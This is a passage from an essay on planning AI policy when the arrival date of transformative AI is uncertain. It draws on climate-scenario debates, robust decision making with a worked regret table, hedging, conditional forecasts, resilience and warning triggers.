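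The think tank chose its five scenarios partly for their relevance, and it considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. The fact that three of the five involve fast progress therefore doesn't mean that fast progress has a 60% chance. The think tank left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. In the Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026, whereas METR found in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Plateau was wrong about the stall, but without likelihoods nobody can say how much that error should count against the think tank.

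Detail makes a story easier to imagine and therefore easier to believe, but every added detail makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event could not happen without the first group's event happening too. Similarly, *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many newspapers reported it as a precise prediction.

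### The dispute over probabilities for climate scenarios

Twenty-five years ago, climate scientists argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It called scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and did not say which were more likely. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of the earlier range had been 3.5°C, so people wanted to know how seriously to take 5.8°C.

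Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that scientists must first assess how likely the warming is. According to the IPCC's (2007) account of his argument, if experts give no probabilities, people will pick whichever scenario they like or treat them all as equally likely, without the techniques experts use to control bias. Some combinations of assumptions that lead to high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, seem less likely than others. Two groups soon estimated 90% ranges for warming of 1.1 to 4.5°C and 1.7 to 4.9°C. The top of each range was about a degree lower than the IPCC's earlier figure.

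Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. The IPCC describes the reason as deep uncertainty, under which experts' probabilities may misrepresent what they know. The scenario writers also unanimously thought that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review.

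Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, reviewed both the need for probabilities and the problems in estimating them, and took a middle position. Any one detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly, but it can represent a group of similar futures, and people can judge one group likelier than another. This approach seems best for AI too. A forecaster shouldn't put a probability on the think tank's story about a failed training run in 2027, but can put one on AI levelling off before 2030 and use the story to illustrate what that might be like.

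Emissions depend on what governments decide, so an expert who tells a government how likely high emissions are is partly predicting that government's own behaviour. Telling a government how likely a deliberate slowdown in AI is raises the same problem. The expert can avoid it by giving a separate forecast for each policy the government is considering.

The dispute started again in 2020, when the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters proposed giving emissions scenarios a single set of best-estimate probabilities. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) agreed that the highest scenario was not among the likeliest, but objected to relying on a single set of probabilities. A sea wall takes years to plan and may stand for more than fifty, so its builders also have to consider unlikely rises in sea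 level. The three researchers preferred an approach that starts from the wall.

### Testing plans against many futures

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two ways to plan. In the usual one, "predict-then-act", analysts settle on probabilities and choose the plan with the best average result. In the other, they start with the plans and look for the futures in which each one fails. *Robust decision making* is a version of the second approach. A *robust* plan does fairly well in a wide range of futures compared with the alternatives. Seven American states have used the method to plan for water shortages along the Colorado River. The steps are roughly these, based on Lempert and colleagues and on RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

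1. The planners write down their aims, their possible plans and what they don't know.
2. A computer runs each plan through a large number of futures, often thousands. Each future combines different guesses about how the world works.
3. The analysts separate the futures in which a plan does well from those in which it does badly, and look for what the bad ones have in common.
4. The planners change the plan to prevent those failures, decide whether the change is worth its cost, and test the plan again. They stop when they can accept the failures that remain.

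In a simplified, invented example, a government wants to prepare for TED-AI, which may arrive early (before January 2029), in a middle period (from then up to January 2033), or late (after that, or never). Plan A spends everything on measures that will be ready within two years, such as emergency security at AI companies. Plan B trains researchers and builds institutions, which takes much longer. The numbers measure how much each plan achieves.

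| | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Plan B | 10 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Mixed plan | 70 | 65 | 70 | 30 |

In testing, plan A does badly if TED-AI comes late, because the plan's measures are out of date by then, and plan B does badly if TED-AI comes early, because nothing is ready. The planners therefore split the budget between the two kinds of measure to form the mixed plan.

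*Regret* is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. If TED-AI comes late, plan B achieves 100 and plan A only 20, so plan A's regret is 80. The mixed plan's regrets across the three futures are 20, 0 and 30. A planner who wants to minimize her largest regret will choose the mixed plan without using any probabilities.

She can also ask which odds would change her mind. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives 28% to the early period, 35% to the middle one and 37% to the late one. The mixed plan's expected value is then

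0.28 × 70 + 0.35 × 65 + 0.37 × 70 ≈ 68,

compared with about 61 for plan B and 50 for plan A. If she gives 90% to the early period and 5% to each of the others, plan A is best with 84.5, and the mixed plan gets about 70. Suppose she always divides the remaining probability equally between the other two periods. She should then switch to plan A if she gives early arrival more than 62%, and to plan B if she gives late arrival more than 52%. Lempert and colleagues recommend reporting results in this form. It is easier to judge whether the chance of early arrival is above 62% than to say exactly what it is.

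A wide forecast doesn't always favour the mixed plan. Ord's forecast implies odds of roughly 10%, 18% and 72% for the same periods, and with those odds plan B wins 84 to 69. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The highest of those figures favours plan A even without counting the chance of arrival during 2028. The mixed plan is most attractive to someone who doesn't know which of these forecasters to trust, because it never scores below 65.

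The best plan depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If early arrival without preparation would be a disaster, plan B should score far below zero in that future. On Ord's odds, the mixed plan becomes better only if plan B's score there drops from 10 to below about −137. Someone who fears that AI could take over the world may well think the score should be that low.

If we choose by regret, adding a plan nobody wants can also change our choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a plan C that achieves 170 if TED-AI comes late and nothing otherwise. The mixed plan's largest regret rises from 30 to 100, because plan C achieves 100 more in the late future. Plan B's largest regret is still 80, so plan B becomes the choice, although neither plan's results have changed. It is therefore safer to use regret to find a plan's weak points than to make the final choice.

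Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many ways more subjective than predict-then-act, because analysts choose the futures and the plans to test. They advise critics to ask which futures and plans the analysts left out. They also think ordinary probabilities work better where science can define the problem tightly, or where planners have little chance to guard against several dangers at once. For AI, the numbers in such a table would be guesses, because nobody can model how a security programme would perform against TED-AI the way water engineers can simulate a river in a dry decade.

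### Hedging, and keeping some slow projects

In Forethought's essay, Ord advises governments, universities and civil society to *hedge* against early arrival by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks people who already work on AI's dangers may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

How much to hedge is harder to say. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against acting early. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, and even if it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s will still have useful experts and ways of testing AI. But hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. People can also use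 the danger of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. They recommend starting with measures that help whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to take burdensome measures that help only if AI arrives early.

Ord also wants people to keep some slow projects. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an influence has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Slow projects can also grow. He and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined and pledged part of their income to charity. But Giving What We Can is a success, and a fair test would include the fields and organisations that failed.

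The 80% depends heavily on the forecast. The table assumes that a slow project is worthless if AI arrives first and that a quick one is certain to finish in time. The last column shows how many times the quick project's value a successful slow project must deliver to be worth choosing.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival within five years | Value kept | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 80% | 1.25x |
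| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | About 55% | 45% | 2.2x |
| A forecaster who expects AI very soon | 80% | 20% | 5x |

Ord observes that someone's best option is often several times better than the second best, so some slow projects are still the best choice even in the last row. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, it would remain the best less often. Ord also notes, in favour of quick work, that few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number who probably will later, so each person's contribution counts for more today.

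His advice is easier for a whole field to follow than for one person. A researcher has to choose between a doctorate and work that will be finished by summer, but a foundation can fund both. If everyone in the field planned for the most likely date, nobody would be preparing for the other possible dates.

People who plan for advanced AI arriving late should also expect the world to have changed by then. Ord suggests that they rely less on the people who now run governments and AI companies, and avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

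Ord fears that some will settle on a late date because it is convenient. A minister who does this is in effect choosing plan B without looking at the first column. Ord also warns against waiting for certainty, because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible.

### Forecasting what a policy would change

A government can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance of some disaster whether a particular law would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues think officials have neglected forecasts partly for this reason, and they recommend *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what would happen under each of several policies. If forecasters put the chance at 20% without the law and 15% with it, the government can weigh a five-point reduction against the law's cost.

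Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and that strict rules would halve the chance of disaster, from 40% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it isn't. Governments have some evidence of whether AI is dangerous, so they adopt strict rules 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of disaster is then 18% if governments adopt the rules and 9% if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but someone who compared them would conclude that the rules double the chance of disaster, when they halve it.

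The comparison goes wrong because the adoption of strict rules is itself a sign of danger. The question writer can avoid this by specifying how capable AI is when the government decides, or by asking forecasters to imagine that the government decided by coin toss.

### The case for resilience

Some measures depend less than others on when AI capabilities arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that society should rely on a broad set of defences against AI's risks, with resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, central among them. They call it the most neglected defence today. The Centre for Future Generations also concludes from its scenarios that societies need more resilience, including in cybersecurity, economic structures, sources of information and institutions.

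Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they think it won't be enough to make the models themselves safe or to keep them out of the wrong hands. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study how trials could become faster.

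Protecting hospitals and power grids makes sense for a planner who is unsure about AI, because the protection is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and some of it also works against human criminals. People with very different forecasts support this approach. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists measures that both groups support, including independent audits, openness from developers, not letting AI control critical systems by itself, and not letting AI improve itself without oversight. Agreement between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it is better evidence that a measure is robust than agreement within either group.

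If organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues think, they will also be slow to build the defences that resilience requires, while a hacker can use a new model without anyone's permission. Slow adoption therefore delays many of AI's benefits more than it delays some of its dangers. Two of the three had proposed a similar approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. A critic, oliviahelens, thinks in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that AI rules and technical safety work are too urgent for such an approach. Only the second objection bears on whether the essay is right. Resilience is worth building for most dates at which AI might arrive, but it helps least if AI arrives before anyone has had time to build it.

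### Triggers, and warnings that come too late

Planners can postpone part of a decision by choosing in advance which events would make them reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off.

The first trigger may be close. METR's November estimate put the time horizon at about one working week. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks by about March 2027. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate. A model's horizon at 80% success can be only a tenth as long, so requiring 80% would delay the trigger by about a year. A government that doesn't settle such details beforehand will argue about them when it should be acting. Outsiders can hardly observe the second trigger, because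 the evidence is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to use a standard measure of how automated their research is, but they recognise that a company may not want to go first.

Past AI milestones are a reason to avoid triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, and they dispute its importance once AI reaches it. It therefore seems best for a trigger to require a review by a named official within a set time, without deciding the response in advance.

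Even when a government can wait for evidence before acting, as with support for workers, it has to start preparing before job losses appear, because better unemployment insurance or retraining takes years to set up. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) similarly argues that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, change them gradually, create new ones or do all three.

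A warning comes too late if the response takes longer than the time left. Suppose a law has an effect two years after the first warning. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in that period. If the warning comes when AI can do tasks that take a person one working week, AI will be able to do tasks that take about two working years by the time the law has an effect. An earlier trigger would leave more time but would also cause more false alarms.

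Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to start by requiring AI companies to be open about their models, then use what they learn to write stricter rules. He worries that detailed rules written too early would be only for show, and laws are hard to undo. But he also thinks powerful AI is one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this leaves little time to gather the evidence, let alone pass a second law.

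Governments can shorten the response by doing the slow parts now, such as drafting the law, hiring the inspectors and setting aside the money. A trigger might then need only four months to take effect, and horizons would roughly double in that time instead of growing a hundredfold. Even this may not be enough if the shortest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues accept that AI would then overtake much of the preparation they recommend, and they advise starting immediately with whatever governments can finish soonest.
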